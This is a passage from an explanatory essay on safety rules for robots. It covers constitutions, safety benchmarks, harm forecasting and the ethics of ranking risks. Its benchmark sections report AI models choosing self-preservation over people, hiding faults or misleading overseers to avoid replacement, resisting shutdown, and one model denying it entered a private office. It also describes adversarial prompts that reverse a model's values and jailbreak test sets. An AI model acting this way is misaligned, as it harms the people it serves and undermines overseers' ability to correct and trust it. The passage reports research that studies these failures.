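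Amendments also make a constitution much longer. One set of 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to 298,000 after ten rounds of amendment, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues warned that a text this long is hard for people to review and slows the model down. Even a short delay could be too long in a rescue like robot A's.

### How much difference does a constitution make?

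The human-labelled part of SciFi-Benchmark has 51 questions with 264 answers, drawn from six works, including "Runaround". Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched the human labels only 21.2% of the time.

The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, they asked the model about each answer. In adversarial mode, they first told it that its sense of good and bad was reversed, though it still had to obey its constitution. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's percentage agreement with people on both benchmarks.

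| Constitution | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversarial | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 23.3 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0 | 70.9 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8 | 45.0 | 83.0 | 56.5 |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5 | 92.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |

*SciFi-Benchmark*'s summary reports that constitutions raised agreement from 79.4% to 95.8% under normal prompts, and from 23.3% to 92.3% under adversarial prompts. These figures are correct, but the 95.8% and the 92.3% come from different constitutions. Asimov's laws with one amendment scored 95.8% under normal prompts but 45.0% under adversarial prompts, slightly worse than guessing. Without the amendment, the laws scored 70.9% under adversarial prompts. The 92.3% came from a list of 128 rules, which scored within one answer of Asimov's original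 laws under normal prompts.

The improvement to 95.8% probably also overstates what the constitution contributed. Adding a constitution changed the model's task from deciding whether an answer was desirable to deciding whether it violated the text, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledged is usually easier. A one-line constitution, "Do what is best for humanity", scored 91.0%, the same as Asimov's laws. That line gives the model almost no new information, so much of the gain may come from changing the question.

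The researchers also tried 182 constitutions on the same small set of answers, so the best one probably benefited from chance. The amended laws and the original ones differ by only nine of the 189 answers.

The ASIMOV results are less encouraging. Asimov's laws scored 1.5 percentage points higher than using no constitution in normal mode, and amending them lowered the score. None of the constitutions in the published table scored above 88.8%. The ASIMOV paper gives 84.3% as its best result, which is one constitution's average across the two modes (87.7% and 80.9%).

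Constitutions helped much more in adversarial mode. Specific rules seem to work best there, because reversing a model's values doesn't change what a rule such as "stay inside the fence" requires. But the test was easier than a real attack, since the adversarial prompt included an instruction to obey the constitution. An attacker would leave that instruction out, or tell the model to ignore the constitution.

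Sermanet and colleagues ran a more realistic test using successful attacks on a self-driving system. They assumed that an attacker had already got the main model to issue a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian, and used a separate model to check it. With some constitutions, the second model caught the bad command in all seven situations. With a four-law version of Asimov's laws, it caught five, and with an amended version, all seven. But it also caught all seven with no constitution when instructed to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. An independent check may therefore matter more than the constitution's content.

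They proposed a physically separate "safety brain" for this purpose but did not build it. Like the Ethical Layer, it would need protection from tampering, because anyone who could edit the file could reverse the rules.

### Safety results for the newest robot models

Google DeepMind's later benchmarks test more than general judgement about what is desirable. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can judge the risk of injury, notice danger developing in a video and respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as the force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

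Newer models do better than those. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models for controlling robots. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model plans tasks, and another model carries out the movements. Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It could stop a humanoid robot when somebody came close and restart it once the area was clear.

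*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The article notes that the 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

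This is rapid progress in restraint. A robot that stops near people, refuses bad requests and asks for help has good safety constraints, but neither of the July announcements mentions a test of whether a robot would accept damage to protect somebody. Stopping when a person comes close could even prevent a rescue, because the robot at the hole has to approach the person to help.

Google DeepMind does not present the models as a substitute for conventional safety engineering. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, also from the company, describes stopping for nearby people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company relies on several layers of protection, which it compares to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others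 should cover.

### Do trained models put people ahead of themselves?

A model that recognises the right answer may not choose it when doing so would lead to its destruction. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani seem too confident on this point. They argued from their results that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions as badly as the machines in fiction do, but even if they are right, an AI can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

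Herrador's PacifAIst benchmark (2025) tests how a model chooses when a system's own interests conflict with people's. The model picks one of four options, one of which is the "pacifist" choice. The conflicts are of three kinds: the system's survival against human safety, its assigned task against human welfare, and honesty against its continued existence. Each question takes a single turn, so the model never carries out its choice or encounters the consequences. Herrador acknowledged that the results might not predict how a working agent would behave.

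*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned PacifAIst's questions into 150 interactive scenarios. In one, the model plays an industrial control system called Aegis-Node-17. Rising pressure threatens to cause an explosion while workers are still inside, and preventing it requires diverting power, which will permanently destroy the control system.

At each step the model receives a description of the scene, explains its reasoning and picks an action, and the simulated world changes in response. In some trials it also receives a short computer-generated video of the scene. Zhao and colleagues recorded whether the outcome was good for the people. They also had GPT-5 judge whether the model had consistently put human interests first, even if its plan failed. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which GPT-5 judged that it had, for each of the five models that received video.

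| Model | Own survival against human safety (51 scenarios) | Task against human welfare (47) | Honesty against own survival (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 86.3 | 72.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 70.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 84.3 | 51.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 53.2 | 11.5 |

The conflict between survival and human safety is the closest to the priority rule. The models put people first in about three-quarters to seven-eighths of these scenarios. With text alone, the best result was 90.2%, from Qwen-Plus. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict ranking like the coded precedence filter, which would put people first every time as long as its predictions were right.

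Putting people first also did not guarantee a rescue. GPT-4o mini put people first in 74.5% of the survival scenarios but achieved a good outcome in only 58.8%. In the rest, it ran out of time or chose the wrong steps, much as the dithering e-puck did.

The models did far worse when they could protect themselves by misleading people and nobody faced immediate harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash put people first in only about one in nine of these cases. In one scenario, a research AI is due for an ethics review, and full disclosure would lead to its replacement. A robot that hid a fault to stay in service would be dangerous, but the Bristol trials could not reveal this danger because their robots had nothing to report and nobody to deceive.

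On average, the models failed a little after the fifth step, too late for a single-turn test to detect. Zhao and colleagues also increased the pressure on models that had initially put people first, and many reversed their decisions, particularly when they had video. A coded rule doesn't have this weakness because it applies the same comparison on every cycle.

Some caution about the scores is reasonable. GPT-5 helped write the scenarios and acted as the judge, and it had the best average result. The judge relied mainly on each model's stated reasoning, which may differ from what produced the action. Zhao and colleagues varied whether the models received video but not whether they had a constitution, so they did not measure how much a written priority rule would have helped.

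*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found similar results in more recent models. It gave 15 models decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. The rate varied widely by model, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In these tests, the models faced deletion or replacement of their software, whereas the e-puck risked damage to its body. A model running on a distant server would survive the loss of a robot it controls. A model that resists deletion might therefore still readily sacrifice a robot arm, and one that accepts shutdown might overprotect expensive equipment. Researchers would have to test separately how a model weighs the robot's safety.

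### From a written scenario to a moving robot

A text scenario usually gives the model the relevant facts, for example that workers are inside the building, that an explosion is coming and that one action will prevent it. A robot has to work these facts out from its sensors and then physically carry out the action.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations twice, first as written hypotheticals and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

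A constitution that forbids handing knives to children might not have helped if the model did not recognise the knife or the child. Other failures had little to do with perception. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often a household robot would fail in these ways.

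Text scenarios are therefore most useful for ruling models out. If a model chooses its own survival when a paragraph states clearly that people will die, there is little reason to trust it with a robot. Passing shows only that a model ranks the outcomes correctly when somebody else describes them. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly object that tests relying on rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Their alternative has 1,632 visual tasks, a third of which follow a situation as it develops.

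Physical trials have been less reassuring than the jailbreak scores. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI systems controlled real robot arms and were asked to perform five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused this task every time and hardly ever refused the others. Its refusals did not amount to a general rule against harming people.

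Adding explicit safety instructions can help considerably. *LEASH* (2026) tests a safeguard that includes a written safety policy for general-purpose models controlling robots. In simulation, the safeguard cut the share of runs in which GPT-6 Astra caused harm from 11.2% to zero and slightly increased the number of tasks the robot completed safely. Gemini 4 Argon also improved, but it appeared to ignore the policy in some runs, so its 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks evidently does not mean that it always follows safety instructions when nobody is attacking it.

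On a physical robot, GPT-6 Astra, Argon and two other models each completed 11 of 13 runs safely and caused no harm in any of the 13. This is encouraging, but a robot that causes harm in one run out of five on average would still go 13 runs without causing harm about one time in 18. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs with the same safeguard. It often failed to follow instructions, and some of the harm came from unstable movement, which rewording a policy would not fix.

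## Can a robot foresee harm well enough?

A priority rule can only rank the outcomes that a robot predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may knock over somebody who was about to stop, or do nothing while somebody falls, even if its rule has been formally proved. Much of the disagreement about the rule is therefore about how well robots can predict harm. People who expect accurate predictions tend to see the rule as a useful safety function, and those who expect poor ones tend to object that it gives robots permission to hit people.

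### What a forecast costs

An internal simulation has to finish before the robot needs to act, so it can spend only a fixed amount of computing on each decision. Roughly,

actions tested = budget / (agents × seconds of look-ahead × cost of the physics)

Suppose a robot's computer can simulate 1,200 agent-seconds per decision, where an agent-second is one second of movement by one simply modelled robot or person.

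| What the robot simulates | Cost of each action | Actions it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Itself and one person, 10 seconds ahead, simple physics | 2 × 10 × 1 = 20 | 60 |
| The same, with four more people | 6 × 10 × 1 = 60 | 20 |
| Six agents, 20 seconds ahead | 6 × 20 × 1 = 120 | 10 |
| Six agents, 20 seconds ahead, physics five times as costly | 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 | 2 |

The physics simulation that needs more computation might predict whether a person who gets bumped will keep their balance, which matters a great deal in a rescue. But it leaves the robot only two actions to evaluate, so the robot can compare standing still with one way of stepping in, but can't look for a gentler way.

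The actual amount of computation may grow more slowly or more quickly than this. According to *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, the Bristol simulator scales well, so adding many more robots with the same control program would have required little extra computation. Simulating people who react to each other would require more, since the number of pairs rises from one with two agents to 15 with six.

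The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially if the robot can switch actions partway through. With five options and a new choice every two seconds, a ten-second look-ahead contains 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. Blum and colleagues avoided this by simulating each action as if the robot would continue it throughout, and they listed the growth in sequences as an unsolved problem. The NAO's Ethical Layer made the same simplification, which is why it could not plan two rescues in a row.

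Designers can limit how much a robot simulates or give it more time to do so. Blum's robot ignored anything outside a small area around it and simulated each action 7.5 to 15 seconds ahead, looking further when the action seemed safe than when it seemed dangerous. Winfield suggested running the simulator only when something nearby starts to move, and slowing the robot down to gain time. These measures suit a robot that is trying not to hit anyone better than one attempting a rescue. A rescuer that slows down may arrive too late, and a 7.5-second forecast doesn't help if it needs nine seconds to reach the hole.

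### The corridor experiment

The best evidence that internal simulation works on real robots comes from a corridor test by Blum and colleagues. Six e-puck robots shared a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One had to get from one end to the other. The other five, standing in for humans, drove around and turned away from obstacles only at close range, like people absorbed in their phones.

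The team counted the robot as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 centimetres. They ran the test 54 times with a consequence engine and 54 times with ordinary infrared obstacle avoidance, using the same starting positions for both.

| Average per run | Obstacle avoidance only | With internal simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.05% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
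| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The time in danger fell from about five seconds per run to well under one, and the robot simulated only about nine actions per cycle. But it travelled 37% further and took 61% longer.

Winfield later wrote that the likelihood of a close approach "falls to zero", which overstates a good result. When the team repeated the whole experiment in simulation, where the same software generated both the robot's predictions and its world, the danger was 0.35%. The gap between 0.35% and 2.05% gives a rough idea of how much danger imperfect prediction added, even in a laboratory.

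The robot also had two advantages it would lose among people. Its simulator contained the exact control program of the other five robots, and motion capture tracked their positions. Even so, the tracking system's axes were misaligned by about 3°, which the team thought was the main source of error in the longer forecasts. A heading error of 3° shifts a forecast by about 5 centimetres over the metre an e-puck can cover in ten seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time, so the same error would shift the forecast by 73 centimetres, more than the width of the hole in the 2014 trials.

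### Predicting a person

Winfield and Vanderelst called the model of the human "potentially the most challenging component" of the Ethical Layer. They modeled a person as walking straight to a goal and stopping only for the robot, so their model predicts that anyone heading for a hole will fall in unless the robot intervenes.

They argued that the model only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require, and gave the example of a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer. That seems right for a shop, where a bad guess causes only brief awkwardness. Blum and colleagues similarly cited research in which simple rules reproduce how pedestrians move along a pavement and how crowds behave in a panic.

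But a rescue depends on predicting what an unusual person will do. Two people can walk towards a hole on the same path at the same speed until the last second, when one looks up and turns aside. To tell them apart earlier, the robot would need evidence of what each has noticed. The NAO already used gaze to guess a person's destination, and a better model might also use it to estimate whether the person has looked at the hole. However, people sometimes look at a hazard without noticing it.

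People also react to the robot. In what Winfield called the pedestrian experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would go straight. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned the same way at once and sidestepped back and forth, as people sometimes do when trying to pass on a pavement. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, described this as happening one time in five, but five runs are too few to establish a rate.

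The dance was harmless in an empty arena. Beside a hole, a person might step aside to let the robot pass and fall in, so a rescuing robot has to predict how its approach will change what the person does. A spoken warning requires less guesswork, because the person's answer shows whether they have noticed the danger.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm does little harm when a robot only avoids people. In the corridor, all the robot's caution delayed it by an average of 12 seconds. A robot that may step in physically, however, can block or hit somebody who was in no danger. If it misses a real danger, the person falls, just as they would have with no robot there. The rescue rule therefore creates new harm only through false alarms, which could be common because most people who walk towards a hole see it in time.

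Suppose 1,000 people walk towards an open trench and 10 of them have not noticed it. In the 2014 scoring, a fall counts as 10 and a collision with the robot as 4. Those scores were only meant for comparing outcomes, but adding them up gives a rough idea of the harm at stake.

| Robot's forecasting | Falls | Collisions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue rule | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Predicts that everyone will walk straight on | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
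| Detects 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 5% of the others | 1 | 59 | 246 |
| Detects 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 1% of the others | 1 | 19 | 86 |

The robot in the third row judges about 95% of people correctly but still does more than twice as much harm as having no robot. To do less harm than having no robot, it could wrongly flag at most 13 of the 990 people who have seen the trench.

The answer changes if the robot only steps into people's paths and they stop without contact. The harm from each intervention might then be 0.5 instead of 4, which would reduce the total in the third row from 246 to about 40, well below the 100 for no robot. Forecasts that are far too inaccurate to justify hitting someone can therefore still justify getting in their way.

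If a designer makes the robot wait for stronger evidence, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers or act too late. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer has to improve the robot's predictions.

### The robot that never acts

A robot also has to predict the right things. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots that each had to rescue their spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it.

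The first robot, R1, found the battery on a wagon and pulled the wagon out of the room. The bomb was on the wagon too. R1 had that information but did not work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

R1D1's designers built it to deduce the side effects of its actions. It proved that moving the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb exploded while it was working on another useless proof.

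They then built R2D1 to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sat outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb went off.

Dennett called this difficulty the frame problem. The name originally referred only to the narrower problem of describing in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved that. They have not solved the wider problem of relevance, because what matters depends on the situation. For instance, a robot taking a cup from a cupboard can usually ignore the spoons, but not if one is in the cup.

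The consequence engine avoids R2D1's failure because it tests a short list of actions for a fixed time and checks each for a few specific results, such as a collision or a fall. It also avoids R1's mistake because, in a physics simulator, a bomb on a wagon moves with the wagon without anyone writing a rule for it. A short list is not necessarily a handicap, since Winfield and Vanderelst cited evidence that people consider only two or three strategies at a time.

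However, a short list settles only when to stop thinking, not what the simulation should include. The encyclopedia attributes this point to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that limiting what a reasoner considers does not explain how to draw the limit. The Bristol designers drew it themselves by simulating only one kind of danger. That was enough for an arena with no other dangers, but a building site also has reversing lorries and loose scaffolding. A robot with a consequence engine will act promptly there, as R1 did, rather than freeze, and may push somebody out of the way of a hole and into the path of a lorry that its simulator left out.

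Gordon Briggs made a similar point about ethical rules in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He imagined a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of drink cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans because it cannot work out what going straight will do.

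A simulator would prevent that accident, but not the harm in another of Briggs's examples, where the operator tells a trusting robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The rule is correct in both cases, but the robot applies it to incomplete or false information.

### Learned world models

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. It compresses what the robot's sensors detect into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change if the robot takes a given action. A safety filter can then check each action before the robot carries it out:

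1. The world model predicts the latent state that the action would lead to.
2. Another network gives that state a safety score. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, define the score as how close the robot would come to failure from there if it behaved as safely as possible. A negative score means that failure is unavoidable.
3. If the score is too low, the filter replaces the action with a safer one.

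The scoring network learned about long-term consequences during training, so the robot does not have to simulate ten seconds of every action. This can make the check fast. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes tests on a real robot arm lifting a bag. A filter that ran the world model for every action ran out of memory above 50 actions, while a version that scored the actions directly could check thousands in 10 milliseconds. Each filter had 20 trials from three starting positions. When the robot's own actions were safe, none of the filters lowered its success rate.

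For tasks like this, then, the main remaining obstacle is accuracy, not computing time. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tested whether a filter would make a real robot lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A filter based on ordinary camera images failed 85% of the time. One that also used infrared succeeded in all 20 trials, although 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

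The camera-only filter failed because an ordinary image does not show heat, and no amount of computing could make up for that. A robot may have just as much trouble seeing whether a pedestrian has noticed a hole.

#### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much needless caution results when a robot's world model can't tell safe moves from dangerous ones. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe moves whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 300 of 1,000 safe moves share a cell with a dangerous one, the overlap is 30%.

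They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell cannot refuse every recorded danger without refusing at least that share of safe moves. Such a filter has to refuse every move in a cell that contains a danger, including the safe ones.

Filters used in practice can make finer distinctions within a cell, but they can't separate two cases that have exactly the same latent state and action. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated navigation task with a ball and a block. The design that gave the filter its own encoder, trained only to tell safe from unsafe, had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

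#### When the model is confidently wrong

A model can also be wrong when its measured uncertainty is low. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Earlier safety filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of them measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree, but the predictors still agreed when they were all wrong.

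Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent errors are large, it widens the range of possible next states and uses the worst safety score among them. It detected the mismatch on the slippery patch and steered away in time.

The same check could show that a pedestrian is not walking as predicted. It would help less with a pedestrian who walks as predicted until the moment they turn.

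#### From objects to people

None of these tasks required a model to predict what a person would do. Data about people in danger would also be much harder to collect. In *AnySafe* (2025), a robot arm sweeps small objects across a table while keeping them out of a forbidden arrangement. The user specifies that arrangement with a picture, which makes it convenient to add a hazard the designers did not list. But the robot's world model learned from 1,300 recorded movements, of which 1,000 were random, and a robot could not safely move at random among people at the edge of a trench.

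Even with better data, these filters would still need a safer fallback, such as lifting the pan or steering away, when they reject an action. At the hole, the robot has no such fallback. If it is unsure whether the person is in danger, standing still may let them fall, and stepping in may hurt somebody who was safe. Both options look bad in the worst case, so considering the worst case does not show which one is cautious.

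### How good is good enough?

A developer could start by running the forecaster at the real site with the rescue behaviour switched off. The robot would record each fall it predicted and what the person then did. Because almost everyone would be safe, false alarms would be easy to count. If about 300 people approached the hole without a false alarm, the developer could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%.

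Missed dangers are harder to measure, because real falls are rare and nobody should wait for them to happen. The developer would have to stage them, perhaps with distracted volunteers and a padded pit. Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets a filter's threshold from recorded dangers so that, on average, the filter misses no more than a chosen share of new ones. Limiting that share to 1% requires at least 99 recorded dangers. The guarantee holds only if new dangers resemble the recorded ones, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment may walk differently from people who really haven't seen a hole.

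Both error rates should describe the forecast the robot has when it must decide whether to act. A model that becomes accurate only half a second before a person falls can't help a robot that needs two seconds to reach them.

These tests would still leave out people's reactions to the rescue itself. The developer would have to repeat them with the robot moving, starting with a spoken warning and then letting it step into someone's path without touching them. The evidence needed at each stage depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. In the trench example, a robot that wrongly flags 5% of careful walkers could reasonably step into their path, but it should not run into them.

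## Does a strict ranking survive uncertainty?

Even a robot's excellent forecasts would usually be probabilities. The robot might predict a 70% chance that the person falls if the robot stands still and a 5% chance if it steps in. Applied to such forecasts, the priority rule would have the robot pick the action with the lowest chance of harm to the person and consider its own safety only to break a tie, but exact ties between probabilities almost never happen.

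### Destroying a robot for one chance in a billion

Suppose a delivery robot worth £20,000 meets a pedestrian on a narrow path beside a canal.

| Robot's action | Chance of serious injury to the pedestrian | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 in a billion | Undamaged |
| Drive into the canal | 1 in a billion | Destroyed |

With these probabilities, the precedence filter removes stopping because its chance of injuring someone is two in a billion, compared with one in a billion for driving into the canal, so the robot drives into the canal. If every robot did this, their owners would lose about a billion robots, worth £20 trillion, for each injury they prevented.

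The Bristol robots never had this problem, because their simulators predicted a single outcome for each action. Two harmless actions usually tied, or came close enough to count as equal under a threshold.

Errors in the forecasts make the problem worse. Suppose a robot estimates each risk from 1,000 simulated runs, and two actions both carry a true risk of 1%. The two estimates will typically differ by a few tenths of a percentage point through chance. Under a strict ranking, that difference decides the choice, so the robot might destroy itself without benefiting anyone.

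The robot's work suffers too, since it also ranks below human safety. A robot that carries hospital supplies poses a tiny risk to everyone in the corridor. Under a strict ranking, it would stay parked to avoid that risk, or leave the supplies behind and follow frail patients in case one tripped.

### The philosophical argument about risk

Philosophers have found the same problem in absolute moral rules. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person has to decide how much doubt about the skier's guilt is acceptable.

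The philosopher Michael Huemer extended the argument to every theory that ranks one kind of reason above any amount of another. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identified three positions that such a theory could take. Applied to a robot, they are:

- Any chance of harm to a person, however small, outranks the robot's safety. This position sends the robot into the canal.
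- The ranking applies only if the harm is certain. A robot's predictions are never certain, so the ranking would never apply, and a large enough loss of property could outweigh even a 99% chance of a fall.
- The ranking applies once the chance of harm passes a set limit. This is closest to how people usually behave, but it produces a paradox.

To see the paradox, suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person. Two skiers threaten two separate groups, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But shooting both is forbidden, because it carries an 11.6% chance of killing at least one innocent person, even though neither shooting affects the other.

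Huemer considered several replies, including one that applies the limit to a whole series of acts, so that the second shot becomes wrong after the first. He objected that this would forbid almost any justice system in a large country. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the limit here, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. If each juror instead counted only their own past verdicts, two jurors hearing the same case might need different amounts of evidence.

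A defender could also limit the risk to each individual. Huemer imagined a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant's risk of being killed is exactly 10%.

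Another reply is that absolute rules should apply only to what a person intends, since people might be certain of their own intentions. This reply cannot help a priority rule, which ranks outcomes.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends moral constraints against this criticism. He argues that the debate has treated several different kinds of theory as one, and he proves formal results, some positive and some negative, about which kinds can handle risk.

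A robot designer, though, can give up a strict ranking without giving up much that people care about, because hardly anyone believes a robot must destroy itself to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to a human. A philosopher who defends an absolute ban on punishing the innocent has more at stake, because many people are convinced that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

### Three ways to loosen the ranking

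A designer could treat small risks to people as zero, give harm to people a heavy but finite weight, or rank only broad classes of outcome. The table compares these methods with a strict ranking, using invented settings:

- The limit treats any risk of serious injury below 1 in 10,000 as zero.
- The finite weight counts one serious injury as equal to the loss of 10,000 robots, and a scratch as a thousandth of a robot.
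- The broad classes are risks below 1 in 10,000, risks from there to 1 in 100, and anything higher.

| What the robot would suffer | Change in the person's risk | Strict ranking | Limit | Finite weight | Broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | From 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A scratch | From 1 in 20,000 to zero | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
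| Destruction | From 1.01 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Destruction | From 5% to 2% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

#### Treating small risks as zero

The limit keeps the robot out of the canal, but it also lets the robot impose any number of small risks on people for trivial reasons. Suppose a robot swerves 100 times a day to avoid scratching its paint, and each swerve has a 1 in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody, which is below the limit. Over a year, its 36,500 swerves would cause 1.8 serious injuries on average, with an 84% chance of at least one. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would seriously injure about 1,800 people a year.

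A designer might instead have the robot ignore small *differences* in risk. This can leave it with no best action at all. Suppose it ignores differences below 1 in 10,000:

| Action | Person's risk | Robot's chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.8 in 10,000 | 50% |
| C | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0% |

B beats A, because the difference for the person is too small to count and B is safer for the robot. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the difference for the person is now 1.6 in 10,000, which is large enough to count. To complete their proof for three tasks, Bremner and colleagues had to assume that cycles like this could not occur. Their own thresholds avoid the problem because everything beyond a fixed distance counts as equally safe, whatever the alternatives.

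#### Heavy but finite weights

Huemer thought the most straightforward solution was to give up infinite weight. If a certain harm has weight *W*, a probability *p* of that harm has weight *p* × *W*. A robot should then accept a loss *L* whenever

reduction in the person's risk × *W* > *L*

With *W* at 10,000 robots, the robot will destroy itself to reduce somebody's risk of injury by more than 1 in 10,000, but not by one in a billion. It also no longer swerves to avoid a scratch when swerving adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring someone, because that chance counts as half a robot and the scratch as a thousandth of one. The calculation always includes small risks, so they cannot add up unnoticed.

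The designer gives up the guarantee that people always come first. With this weight, saving 20,000 robots from a warehouse fire would take priority over preventing one certain serious injury. A robot that can lose only itself will never face that choice, so it would behave almost exactly like a robot with a strict ranking, except when the risks are tiny. The harder problem is probably political, because somebody has to publish a figure for how many robots an injury is worth, and a manufacturer could choose a low one.

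The weight must also allow for probabilities. Blum and colleagues' penalty of 100 times the largest ordinary score worked as a veto because their simulator predicted either danger or no danger. If the chance of danger were 0.5% and the penalty were multiplied by that chance, it would be only half the largest ordinary score, and good progress towards the destination could outweigh it.

#### Ranking broad classes

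Broad classes suit a robot with rough forecasts. Even if its estimates are wrong by a factor of two, it will usually put an action in the right class, whereas under a strict ranking the same error might reverse its decision. The classes are also easy to explain to the public.

But the robot then ignores large differences in risk within a class and overreacts to small ones at the boundaries. In the table, it does not sacrifice itself to cut someone's risk from 5% to 2%, but it does for a reduction of 2 in a million that crosses a boundary. More classes would reduce the differences it ignores but create more boundaries. A designer could instead use weights within each class, though this would not remove the sudden change at the boundary.

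### The next person who needs help

The methods so far all treat the robot as property. But a robot that destroys itself cannot help the next person, so its safety is partly a human interest. Murphy and Woods had a similar reason for requiring robots to protect themselves.

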